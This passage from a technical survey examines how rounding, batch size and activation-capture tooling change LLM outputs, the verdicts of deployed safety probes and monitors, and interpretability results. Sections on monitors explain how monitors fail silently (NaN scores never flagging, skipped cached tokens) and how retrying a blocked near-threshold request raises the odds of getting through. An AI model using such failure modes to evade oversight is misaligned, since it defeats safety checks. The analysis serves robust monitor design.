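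In Xin and colleagues' test, the still larger Llama-3.1-70B gave answers that changed with server load. Size alone evidently doesn't prevent divergence, but these experiments used different tasks and answer lengths, so they don't show whether larger models are more or less stable.

### When rounding changes the choice of expert

In a mixture-of-experts model, the margin condition also applies to each router, which selects the k experts with the highest scores. If no score changes by more than e, the selection can change only when the kth and (k+1)th scores are at most 2e apart.

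The consequences differ from those of ordinary rounding. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs, so replacing expert a with expert b changes it by roughly

g × (E_b(x) − E_a(x))

where g is the weight of the last chosen expert and E(x) is an expert's output. The two experts have nearly equal scores, but they may compute very different things. Halving the rounding error makes such a swap less likely without making it any smaller when it happens.

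*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* measured this on Qwen3-30B-A3B by running the same text through an inference engine and a training engine. About 10% of router decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The divergence between the engines' token probabilities was 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model (one without separate experts). Forcing the training engine to use the experts the inference engine had chosen reduced the divergence in Qwen3-30B-A3B to 0.00075, so most of the extra divergence came from routing.

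*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* compared Hugging Face Transformers with vLLM on an older model, Qwen1.5-MoE, both in bf16. On average, the two chose different experts in 3.69 of 24 layers at each position, and they agreed in every layer at only 8% of positions. The differences between their token log-probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.336, compared with 0.079 for a dense model. At positions where all the experts matched, the standard deviation was still 0.240. Different experts at earlier tokens may explain some of this, because attention at later tokens uses the keys and values computed at earlier ones, but the experiment couldn't isolate that effect.

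Near-ties become more common as developers divide a model into more experts. In *MoE Pretraining*, Esther Xin (2026) trained small models of the same total size with 8 to 64 experts, and the share of near-tied routing decisions rose from 2.7% to 23% as the number of experts increased. Early in training, the decisions that differed between two runs were almost always near-tied. Having more experts made routing less repeatable but didn't make the models' outputs differ more, perhaps because each expert contributed less. Xin compared models during training, when differences also affect the weights, so the results support the mechanism but don't show how often routing would change in a finished model.

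### Single answers and averages

Average accuracy can barely change even when many answers do, because gains and losses cancel. Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on 100 GSM8K problems in both bf16 and fp16. The model got nine problems right only in bf16 and ten only in fp16, so 19 answers changed between right and wrong, but accuracy only rose from 27% in bf16 to 28% in fp16.

Suppose a share c of n prompts change between right and wrong, independently and with equal chances in each direction. The difference in accuracy then has a standard deviation of

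√(c / n)

With c = 0.19, this is 1.2 points for 1,319 prompts, 4.4 points for 100, and 8 points for 30, the number in AIME'24. The score on a small benchmark can therefore change by several points even when the disturbance makes the model neither better nor worse.

A model's average score over many prompts shifts when the changes in its answers favour one direction. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five inference engines with Hugging Face Transformers, using greedy decoding in fp16 and one prompt at a time. On GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the scores of three of the five models varied by less than 0.4 points across the engines. But the Qwen-based DeepSeek reasoning model scored 78.5% in Transformers and 61.9% in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally.

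Ollama's answers to those problems disagreed with Transformers' in 27% of cases. If all of those disagreements had been random changes between right and wrong, the formula would give a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 16.6. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same model's answers were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter in Ollama than in Transformers, which also suggests a systematic cause. Pape and colleagues trace the differences between engines partly to default settings for processing logits, and also to custom kernels and other optimisations.

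A capture method that only changes rounding should therefore barely affect the average score on a large benchmark, even if many individual answers change. A method that drops a soft-cap or a mask can shift the average because it changes the function the model computes for every prompt.

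## Effects on probes and monitors

A probe turns an activation into a score and compares the score with a threshold. A small disturbance can change the result only if the score is already close to the threshold. The best measurements of how often this happens come from runs with different batch sizes and number formats. All of those runs captured activations, so they are evidence about rounding in general but can't show whether capture itself changes the result.

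### Probes in deployed systems

In January 2026, Google and Anthropic both described probes built for live models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the user's input at a single layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google used the findings when it added misuse probes to Gemini.

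Anthropic's system also monitors the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, a fine-tuned copy of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

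z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

Developers often train a probe on activations saved from a run set up for that purpose. A live server chooses its batch size according to demand and may use a different number format, engine or capture tool. Some differences are deliberate. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, although Gemini accepts about a million tokens, because training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over a sliding window of 16 tokens in training, but use a moving average on the live server because it requires storing only one number.

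Researchers with limited hardware may train probes on a compressed model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) used an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one consumer graphics card. The paper fixes its random seeds and data splits so that a rerun reproduces the probe results, but the results may differ on a server running the 16-bit model.

*The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) set probe thresholds on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using system prompts (the instructions at the start of a conversation) dated 26 April 2026, then tested the probes with 25 other dates. In the deeper half of the model, the probes missed at most 0.3% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) on any date. Changing the date changes the input, so this test doesn't measure the effect of rounding, but fixing the threshold in one condition and measuring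 errors in the others is a sound method.

### How far batch size and number format move activations

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (September 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in fp32, bf16 and fp16. It recorded the residual stream at four depths, for the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. The table shows the typical distance between two runs' activations at the last prompt token, as a percentage of the activation's length.

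| Change between runs | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in bf16 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.49% |
| Batch size, in fp16 | 0.17% | 0.13% | excluded |
| Batch size, in fp32 | 0 | 0 | 0.00005% |
| From fp32 to bf16 | 1.0% | 0.85% | 0.44% |

Changing the batch size moved activations about eight times as far in bf16 as in fp16, which matches fp16's three extra bits of precision. In Gemma, it moved them slightly further than converting the whole model from fp32 to bf16 did. The Llama and Qwen figures show the same pattern, but their fp32 runs used a different GPU, so the last row combines the effects of changing precision and changing GPU for those models.

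Deeper layers were only about 1.6 times as noisy as the third, so the differences didn't compound from layer to layer. Activations from batches of 4 and 16 differed about as much as those from batches of 4 and 8, which suggests no steady drift as the batch grew. The rounding noise behaved as if it were drawn at random for each batch size, so a developer couldn't correct for it by adding a constant to the probe's score.

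### How often verdicts changed

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* trained probes on two tasks, telling positive film reviews from negative ones and spam text messages from ordinary ones. The probes included linear probes (logistic regression) and small neural networks of two sizes. The paper trained each probe at a batch size of 4 in one format and tested it in every other configuration available for that model. Excluding Gemma in fp16 left 768 probes.

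To count flips, the paper applied last-layer probes trained on fp32 activations to the same texts in two runs and checked whether each probe's verdicts matched. The columns for matching and diverged text separate cases by whether the two runs had generated the same tokens at every recorded position.

| Token that the probe reads | Flip rate, all texts | Flip rate, matching text | Flip rate, diverged text | Average change in accuracy (points) |
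|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

At the prompt, the exact flip rate across all changes of batch size and format was 0.076%, or about one verdict in 1,300. When only the batch size changed, the rate was 0.14% in bf16 and 0.018% in fp16. In fp32, none of the 201,960 verdicts changed, including those on generated tokens.

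Diverged texts made up about a fifth of the comparisons and accounted for 96% of the flips at the 20th token. Most of these flips must come from the different words, not from the texts being harder to classify, because the same texts had a flip rate of only 0.11% at the prompt, before the runs had generated anything. Undetected differences in the text may also explain part of the small flip rate on matching text, since tokens could be compared only at the recorded positions.

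A monitor can be right to give different verdicts on different text. If rounding leads a model to write a harmful answer in one run and a harmless one in another, an output monitor should flag only the harmful one. In this study, the correct label depended on the review or message in the prompt, not on what the model wrote next, so the 12.9% is a poor guide to how often an output monitor would change its verdict.

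### From the first token to the twentieth

Changing the batch size in bf16 changed the first generated token for 2.1% of texts. At the 20th token, the two runs had different tokens for 25%. If every token had an independent 2.1% chance of starting a divergence, the expected share would be higher:

1 − (1 − 0.021)²⁰ ≈ 0.35

One likely reason for the gap is that close calls cluster in certain texts. If half the texts had a 4.2% chance of a flip at each token and the other half had none, the average would still be 2.1%, but only 29% of texts would diverge within 20 tokens. Later tokens may also be easier to predict than the first. Runs that diverged and then agreed again explain little of the gap, since only 25.8% of texts differed at any recorded position. The first token's flip rate is therefore at best a rough guide to how often longer answers will change.

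The same bf16 disturbance changed 2.1% of the model's first tokens but only 0.14% of the probes' verdicts on the prompt. A probe for an easy task usually separates its two answers by a wide margin, whereas the model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens, and its top two candidates are often nearly equal.

### Why accuracy hides flips

A probe's accuracy, like a model's benchmark score, can stay almost the same while individual verdicts change, because newly correct verdicts offset newly incorrect ones. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, 6,671 verdicts at the 20th token changed from the first class to the second and 6,813 changed the other way. As a result, the flip rate was about nine times the average change in accuracy. Accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points across 1,392 comparisons at the prompt, and by up to 2.35 points on generated tokens.

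The factor of nine depends on the size of the test set. If verdicts change at random between right and wrong, accuracy typically differs by √(c/n), where c is the share of verdicts that change and n is the number of reviews. For c = 0.0276 and the 1,066 film reviews in the test set, that is 0.5 points. With 100,000 reviews it would be only 0.05 points, although the same share of verdicts would change. A larger test set therefore makes accuracy look more stable without making individual verdicts more reliable.

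The probes' ranking of the texts barely changed. Their AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, moved by at most 0.05 points on average at any position. The study trained each probe only once, so its results can't be used to compare this change with the effect of retraining a probe from a different random start. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times on data for other tasks, using the model Gemma 2 9B. The best of the 100 beat the median by 1.1 AUROC points on average. Picking the best of 100 exaggerates the usual difference between two probes, but retraining probably still changes AUROC more than changing the batch size does.

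### Gemma 3 in fp16

Some of Gemma 3's activations exceed fp16's range and become infinite. Operations such as dividing infinity by infinity then give NaN ("not a number"). In the fp16 runs of Gemma-3-4B, *Same Probe, Different Numbers* found NaN in all the logits and in every activation it recorded from the three deeper layers, whatever the dataset or batch size. The third layer's activations stayed finite, but those recorded after the prompt were meaningless because the model was choosing tokens from NaN logits. Users had reported the problem to Hugging Face in March 2025 and traced it to the way Gemma scales its token embeddings, combined with large normalisation weights.

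A monitor can fail silently when its score is NaN. Under standard floating-point rules, NaN is not greater than, less than or equal to any value, so code that raises a flag when `score > threshold` will never flag a NaN score.

If the whole model runs in fp16, its garbled output should reveal an overflow. But the model may run normally in bf16 while the capture code stores activations in fp16 to save space. An activation of 70,000 then becomes infinite only in the copy that the probe reads. A linear probe multiplies it by a weight, so the score becomes plus or minus infinity, depending on the weight's sign. The monitor then flags either every request with such an activation or none of them, while the model's answers look normal.

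### How far the results reach

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* used batches that were small for a live server and short inputs of 128 tokens, including padding. Its three models were dense and had at most 8 billion parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding can also send a token to a different expert, which may change the token's activation by much more than 1%.

Detecting spam is also easier than detecting danger. The spam probes classified 91% to 99% of the text messages correctly. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), safety probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 score of 99% on one benchmark but only 83% and 84% on two others. The F1 score penalises both false alarms and misses. A harder task usually leaves more examples near the threshold, so the flip rate would probably be higher for safety probes.

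Khatri and Chan (August 2026) reproduced safety probes on several model families in *Do All LLMs Know When They're Being Harmful?* According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, they found that batch size left prompt activations largely unchanged. This agrees with the later results, but the two papers share an author, and stable activations don't rule out flipped classifications near a strict threshold.

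Neither result tests the effect of capture itself. A capture point that forces queries and keys into bf16 causes the same kind of disturbance as changing the batch size, so it probably affects a probe that reads the prompt by a similar amount, though nobody appears to have measured this.

### Strict thresholds and rare attacks

Almost all requests to a public model are harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted error in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks. False alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions counted less than either. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds for their comparisons so that each classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

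A strict threshold lies far out in the tail of the scores for harmless requests, where few requests are close enough to flip. For small disturbances,

flip rate ≈ f(τ) × m

where f(τ) is the density of scores at the threshold τ and m is the average size of the change in a score. As an illustration, suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and change by an average of 1% of their standard deviation:

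| Share of requests flagged | Flip rate | Changed verdicts per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40% | 8 |
| 1% | 0.027% | 27 |
| 0.1% | 0.0034% | 34 |

Tightening the threshold so that the monitor flags 0.1% of requests instead of 50% makes the flip rate more than 100 times smaller, but the set of flagged requests becomes about four times less stable. Of a million requests, the strict monitor would flag 1,000, and about 34 verdicts would change between runs. Applying the study's 0.076% directly would give 760 changed verdicts, close to the number of flags. Neither number is a forecast for a real monitor, because the result depends on how that monitor's scores are distributed.

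The overall flip rate is also a poor measure of how often rounding changes verdicts on attacks. Suppose 100 of the million requests are attacks and rounding changes the verdict on ten of them. This adds only 0.001 percentage points to the overall rate, so an operator has to measure flips on attacks separately. Many attacks may lie close to the threshold. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests missed 8.6% of short, direct attacks and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories.

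*Same Probe, Different Numbers* reports the share of positives a probe catches when its false-alarm rate is 1%, which is the paper's closest measurement to a strict threshold. That share moved by at most 0.34 points on average. But this measure normally uses a new threshold for each run, whereas a deployed monitor keeps the threshold its developers chose.

A second classifier reduces the harm from flips. In Anthropic's trial, fewer than one in 100 escalated queries ended in a refusal, so most flips at the first threshold would only have changed how many queries the second classifier examined. But if a flip moves an attack's score just below the first threshold, the second classifier never examines it. Google's researchers tested a design with two thresholds, in which the probe decides clear cases and a language model decides those in between. In that design, rounding could change the probe's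 verdict from "harmless" to "harmful" only if it moved the score across the whole middle band.

### Scores that combine many tokens

A monitor often has to combine the scores of many tokens into one. If rounding changes no token's score by more than e, the average, moving average and maximum can't change by more than e either. A sum over n tokens can change by as much as n × e. The limit of e doesn't apply to probes that use attention to weight the tokens, because rounding changes the weights as well as the scores.

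Averaging also partly cancels independent errors, shrinking them by a factor of about 100 over 10,000 tokens. A maximum depends on a single token, so it doesn't get this reduction.

The method used to combine a probe's results across tokens can matter far more than rounding. Kramár and colleagues tested linear probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that used a plain average missed 99% of attacks because a short harmful passage hardly affected the result. Using the maximum of a moving average cut the missed attacks to 1.7%, but raised the share of ordinary long prompts flagged from 0.5% to 13.6%. A developer who tests one method and deploys another can't rely on the error rates from the test.

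Monitors can also fail because of missing tokens. When a server finds the beginning of a prompt in its KV cache, it skips the forward pass for those tokens, so a hook captures nothing from them. Losing a few tokens may hardly affect a monitor that averages over tokens, but one that takes the maximum will miss an attack if the only token that reveals it was skipped.

### Monitors that compare neighbours

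Some monitors compare a new activation with stored examples and take the majority label of the nearest ones. Rounding can reorder neighbours that are almost equally far away. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* compared the sets of ten nearest neighbours between bf16 runs with different batch sizes. At the prompt, their overlap averaged 0.95 and was 0.70 in the worst case. Overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number that appear in either set, so replacing one neighbour lowers it to 9/11, or 0.82. At the 20th generated token, the average was below 0.5 in all three models, mostly because the runs were processing different text.

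The paper didn't test whether such changes would alter a monitor's verdict. Replacing one neighbour can't reverse the majority when nine of ten share a label, but it can tip a five-to-five split. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) found that compressing a search model's weights to 4 bits and its activations to 8 bits changed 20% to 30% of retrieval results. This compression causes a much larger disturbance than ordinary bf16 rounding, but works in the same way.

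### Monitors that trigger an action

When a monitor's verdict triggers an action, flipping that verdict has lasting effects. In Anthropic's design, a single flag during an answer blocks everything after it. In the conditional refusal steering that Blum and colleagues list, a tiny difference in an activation can determine whether the model is steered strongly towards refusing. Comparing average activations wouldn't reveal this, because the disturbance before the decision is small and the change after it is intentional.

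Users can also resubmit a blocked request. If its score is so close to the threshold that the monitor blocks it only 90% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten identical attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Real attempts may not be independent, since they may run with the same batch shape and round identically. Rewording a request would usually change its score far more than rounding does. An operator can stop identical retries from getting through by storing the first verdict and reusing it.

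### When a verdict can be trusted

Suppose an operator runs the same texts with every capture method and batch size the server might use, and no score changes by more than e. Any score further than e from the threshold then gives the same verdict in all those conditions. The operator can treat scores within e of the threshold as undecided and send them to a second classifier. For a probe that reads the prompt, *Same Probe, Different Numbers* suggests that few requests would score that close to the threshold.

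Whether the monitor's earlier test results still apply depends on what has changed since:

| Change | Earlier test results |
|---|---|
| New batch size, fp32, same GPU and kernels | Should still apply |
| New batch size or extra rounding from capture, bf16, probe reads the prompt | Should apply to clear cases, but need checking at a strict threshold |
| The same change, but the probe reads generated text | Need measuring again, unless decoding is deterministic and capture leaves it unchanged |
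| New number format, engine, attention kernel or way of combining tokens | Need measuring again |
| Infinite or NaN values, a missing token that the probe needs, or the wrong tensor | Don't apply, and the verdict is void |

Reading the wrong tensor is the hardest of these faults to notice. A probe trained on the residual stream may still return an ordinary-looking score if it receives vLLM's MLP update by mistake. Measuring the flip rate wouldn't expose the mistake, since a monitor that reads the wrong tensor can give the same wrong verdict every time.

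## Effects on interpretability findings

Whether capture can undermine an interpretability finding depends mainly on which runs the researcher compares.

| Claim | Example | Exposure to capture |
|---|---|---|
| About the instrumented run itself | "In this run, the head attended to the name" | Low, if the record is accurate |
| Comparing two runs instrumented alike | "Replacing the head's output lowered the logit by 2" | Low for large effects, high for effects near the size of rounding |
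| Carried over to the deployed model | "The deployed model uses this head to find the name" | Depends on how closely the research set-up matches the server |
| Comparing an instrumented run with a plain one | "Removing the head changed the answer", with hooks only in the second run | Highest |

A claim about a single instrumented run survives even if capture changed the computation, because the claim describes the changed computation. For the two comparisons, write the measured output of a run as

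m = y + b + r

where y is what the plain model would output in exact arithmetic, b is a shift that capture adds, and r is the run's rounding error. If both runs have capture on and b is the same in each, it cancels:

m₁ − m₂ = (y₁ − y₂) + (r₁ − r₂)

If only run 1 has capture on, b remains and looks like part of the effect.

The rounding errors don't cancel in either case. If they are independent and each has standard deviation s, their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4s. The shift b may not cancel completely either. A missing soft-cap, for example, changes large attention scores more than small ones, so it can shift the two runs by different amounts.

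Rounding is deterministic, but nobody can predict its effect on a new input. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, Wu and Xu (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in nine configurations and repeated 25 prompts in each. Every configuration reproduced its own logits exactly, so repeating a run wouldn't have revealed how much rounding affected it. An intervention changes the numbers that later layers receive, and those layers then round differently.

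Researchers can accidentally compare an instrumented run with a plain one, for instance by measuring a model's normal behaviour in a fast engine and its behaviour without some component in a hooked, eager copy. The measured effect of removing the component then includes the effects of every other difference between the two programs. In *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, Lu and Ni (2026) changed only the order of additions in Qwen3-8B, with no intervention, and measured a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per sequence between the two runs. An intervention with an effect of that size would be hard to distinguish from no intervention.

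### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another to measure its effect on the output. Suppose a model reads "The war lasted from year 1745 to 17" and must complete it with a later year. A researcher runs a corrupted version of the prompt, copies one attention head's output from that run into the original run, and checks how much the preference for later years falls. A common measure of this preference is the logit difference, the logits of correct answers minus those of incorrect ones.

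Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.125 apart. If patching raises a logit by 0.05 and the model stores its logits in bf16, the measured effect depends on where the logit started:

| Exact logit before | Exact logit after | Stored before | Stored after | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.00 | 20.05 | 20.000 | 20.000 | 0 |
| 20.03 | 20.08 | 20.000 | 20.125 | 0.125 |

No single prompt can measure the effect correctly as 0.05. But if the starting logits are spread evenly between the storable numbers, the effect pushes the logit across a rounding boundary on 0.05/0.125 = 40% of prompts, and the average measurement is 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05. The standard deviation is 0.061 for one prompt and 0.006 for an average over 100. Averaging over 100 prompts therefore makes it easy to measure an effect that can vanish on a single prompt, at least if this last rounding is the only error.

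Pythia-70M, a small model popular in interpretability research, is a more extreme case. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that its logits share a large offset, which doesn't affect the softmax output. The median logit is 1,061. Adjacent bf16 numbers of that size are 8 apart, but the top two logits typically differ by 0.73. Running the model in bf16 raised its average loss from 4.55 to 6.68 nats. With bf16 weights but fp32 arithmetic, the loss was 4.56. Patching experiments on the bf16 version would miss many effects that change logits by several units.

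Having the final matrix multiplication produce fp32 results avoids this. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) did so with Gemma 2 9B, running the rest of the model in fp16 and processing one sentence per pass. The fp32 output removes the coarsest rounding, but a small change can still disappear earlier, when a layer adds it to a large number in the residual stream.

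The choice of method often matters more than the number format. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that patching GPT-2 small on the year task identified five attention heads when measured by logit difference, but only three of those five when measured by probability. Both results were averages over 300 prompts corrupted in the same way.

Attribution patching is a faster method that estimates the effects of many components from gradients, which describe how the output responds to small changes. Gradients can be less reliable in bf16 than the forward pass. In a study of quantisation rather than interpretability, Lu and Ni compared bf16 and fp32 gradients for 1,280 sequences in Qwen3-8B. Their squared-gradient measure was about the same in both formats for most sequences, but the bf16 value was more than ten times too large for under 1% of them,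 and more than 1,000 times too large for one.

Four of these failures were traced layer by layer. The gradient's error was at most 13% near the output but 14 to 117 times the size of the correct gradient near the input. Two ordinary sequences had errors of 13% and 99% near the input. Computing the gradients for the lower half of the model in fp32 removed almost all of the error.

Attribution patching multiplies gradients by activation differences instead of squaring the gradients. In Lu and Ni's data, a similar product of gradients and weight changes was barely affected, perhaps because errors of opposite sign cancelled. Attribution scores may therefore be less affected than the squared measure. However, an early-layer score computed in bf16 from one prompt still needs checking in fp32.

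### Circuits

A circuit is a small part of a model that researchers believe is responsible for a particular behaviour. Its edges are connections between components such as attention heads. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a method that starts at the output and patches one edge at a time. If the output changes by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the edge. It then examines the components that feed into the remaining edges. If a rounding error causes ACDC to remove an important edge, it can therefore also miss the components that feed into that edge.

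*PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much precision ACDC needs. In one task, indirect object identification, GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They scored ACDC by the probability that it ranks a random edge from the known circuit above a random edge outside it. The score was 0.98 with the model in fp32. It fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they rounded all weights and activations to 8 bits.

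Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. Some effects were too small for the 8-bit format and became zero. Others disappeared when the model added them to larger numbers. The format has 4 significant bits, so the numbers it can represent between 16 and 32 are 2 apart, and 20 + 0.5 rounds back to 20.

Keeping only the head under test in fp32 restored the score to 0.96, with the other heads in 8 bits and the rest of the model in bf16. In a separate test, the score was 0.96 with the other heads in 16 bits, 0.93 in 8 bits and 0.61 in 4 bits. Precision evidently matters most in the component being patched. Any rounding from capture is finer than the 8-bit rounding tested here, since bf16 has 8 significant bits and its steps are 16 times smaller than those of the 8-bit format. The experiment shows the mechanism, but capture probably does less damage.

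Many circuits consist of the K edges with the highest scores. As with the choice of experts in a mixture-of-experts model, rounding can change the selection only if the scores on either side of the cutoff are nearly equal. For example, if K is 100 and the edges ranked 100th and 101st score 0.0312 and 0.0309, an error of 0.0002 in each score can swap them. A claim that the first edge belongs to the circuit and the second doesn't would then depend on rounding.

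The choice of prompts causes much larger changes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured exact edge scores in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With a common gradient-based approximation, it often exceeded the mean. They also drew 100 new samples from each dataset and searched for the circuit again each time, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the edges that appeared in either.

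For circuits of 100 edges, an overlap of 56% means that about 28 edges differ, so rounding would have to swap about that many to match the effect of choosing different prompts. Swapping a single edge would leave an overlap of 98%. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 80%.

Some of this instability is avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a scoring method that gives more consistent circuits, and recommends analysing each prompt template separately because different templates activate different circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) includes a component only if it is selected often enough across many random variations of the data, and otherwise abstains. With this method, circuits from different random seeds overlapped by 97% on average for image models. Abstaining should also protect against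 rounding, because borderline components are the most likely to change.

These studies varied the data and the random choices in the analysis, not the arithmetic. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also found that circuits change with reasonable choices of method. It states that its random seeds select the prompts and don't measure hardware nondeterminism.

### Sparse autoencoders

For each of its features, a sparse autoencoder computes a number u from the model's activation. Gemma Scope, Google's collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, then applies a rule called JumpReLU, which sets most features to zero:

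z = u if u > θ, and z = 0 otherwise

where z is the feature's reported strength and θ is a threshold learned for that feature. If θ is 2, a feature with u = 2.01 has a strength of 2.01. If rounding lowers u to 1.99, the strength drops to zero. A change of 0.02 has become a change of 2.01, and a researcher would say that the feature is off.

Few features are likely to be that close to their thresholds. Changing the batch size in bf16 typically moved activations by about 1% of their length. For an activation with 4,096 elements and a length of 100, that is a disturbance of length 1. If the disturbance points in a random direction and the feature's own direction has a length of 1, u typically changes by only about 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016. But *Same Probe, Different Numbers* found that the disturbance was largest in roughly the directions in which the activations vary most, so some features may move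 considerably more.

Numerical precision hardly affects the average quality of sparse autoencoders. *Gemma Scope* (2024) compared fp32 with bf16 for both the language model and the autoencoders, and found a negligible difference in how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. This doesn't rule out changes in individual features on individual tokens.

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) tested whether individual features survive quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits. Duan rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, kept the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fixed, and ran the original and rounded models on the same text. A feature survived if its strengths in the two models had a correlation above 0.9. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

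| Bits per weight, Gemma-2-2B | Features that survived | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% |

With 7 bits, the model predicted the text better even though nearly a fifth of the features had changed noticeably. Good performance therefore doesn't guarantee that features found in the original model still describe the compressed one. Features with weak peaks were the least likely to survive. With 6 bits, 5% of features in the weakest quarter did, compared with 92% in the strongest.

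Capture should do much less damage. Rounding weights to 8 bits changed them by about 1.2% on average, and 99.1% of features survived, while one rounding to bf16 changes a number by at most 0.4%. However, a correlation over 500,000 tokens can stay high even if a feature switches on or off at a few of them. Duan also excluded features that were active on at most one token in 1,000, which could include those most relevant to a study of rare behaviour.

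### Neurons in quantised models

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared 16-bit models with 8-bit and 4-bit versions. They counted "dead" neurons, whose activations stayed close to zero throughout a dataset, and "salient" neurons, which contributed strongly to predictions. The number of dead neurons hardly changed. In Phi-2's first layer, for instance, 21.51% were dead in the 16-bit model and 21.46% in the 4-bit one.

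The number of salient neurons changed more. The table shows totals for the first, middle and last layers on a set of yes-or-no questions.

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

Singh and Sajjad found no change drastic enough to be a reason against quantisation. But the number of salient neurons can stay the same even when different neurons become salient. Llama-2-7B had almost the same number in 16 and 8 bits, but many of them could be different neurons. A neuron counted as salient only if its contribution exceeded 80% of the largest, so small changes could move neurons across that threshold. In Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-3B, the 8-bit count differed more from the original than the 4-bit count did,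 so more rounding doesn't always change the count more.

### Attention maps

Researchers usually switch to eager attention to record an attention map, a plot of a model's attention weights. Wu and Xu measured how this switch affected the first token of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to 500 questions. They didn't record any attention maps, but they changed the same kernel.

In bf16, the largest change in any logit averaged 2.08, and the most probable token changed for 40 questions (8%). In fp32, the average was 0.00006 and no token changed. Wu and Xu attribute the difference to the extra rounding in eager attention. In bf16, eager attention was also less accurate than fused attention in this model. Its logits differed from those of the fp32 model by 2.07 on average, compared with 0.26 for fused attention.

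An attention map recorded with eager attention can still explain an answer that the model generated with eager attention. If the answer came from the fused kernel, the map describes a different run, whose answer would have started differently for one question in 12 in this test. Averages over many prompts are safer, since the ranking of attention heads changed very little in the earlier comparison of attention statistics. Neither averaging nor fp32 solves the problem for models such as Gemma 2, where the two implementations may compute different functions.

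### The case that the concern is minor

No published interpretability finding is known to have been overturned because reading the model's internals changed its computation. The closest case is the set of bugs that Dumas found after an update to the Transformers library, but in that case the hooks recorded the wrong data without changing what the model computed. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that reading internals is safe, because few researchers have checked.

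Most findings probably hold despite rounding errors, because well-known results usually involve large effects. If patching an attention head lowers a logit difference by 3, a rounding error of 0.1 wouldn't change the conclusion. Researchers also average over many prompts, which reduces the effect of independent rounding errors, and the choice of prompts already causes more variation than rounding is likely to.

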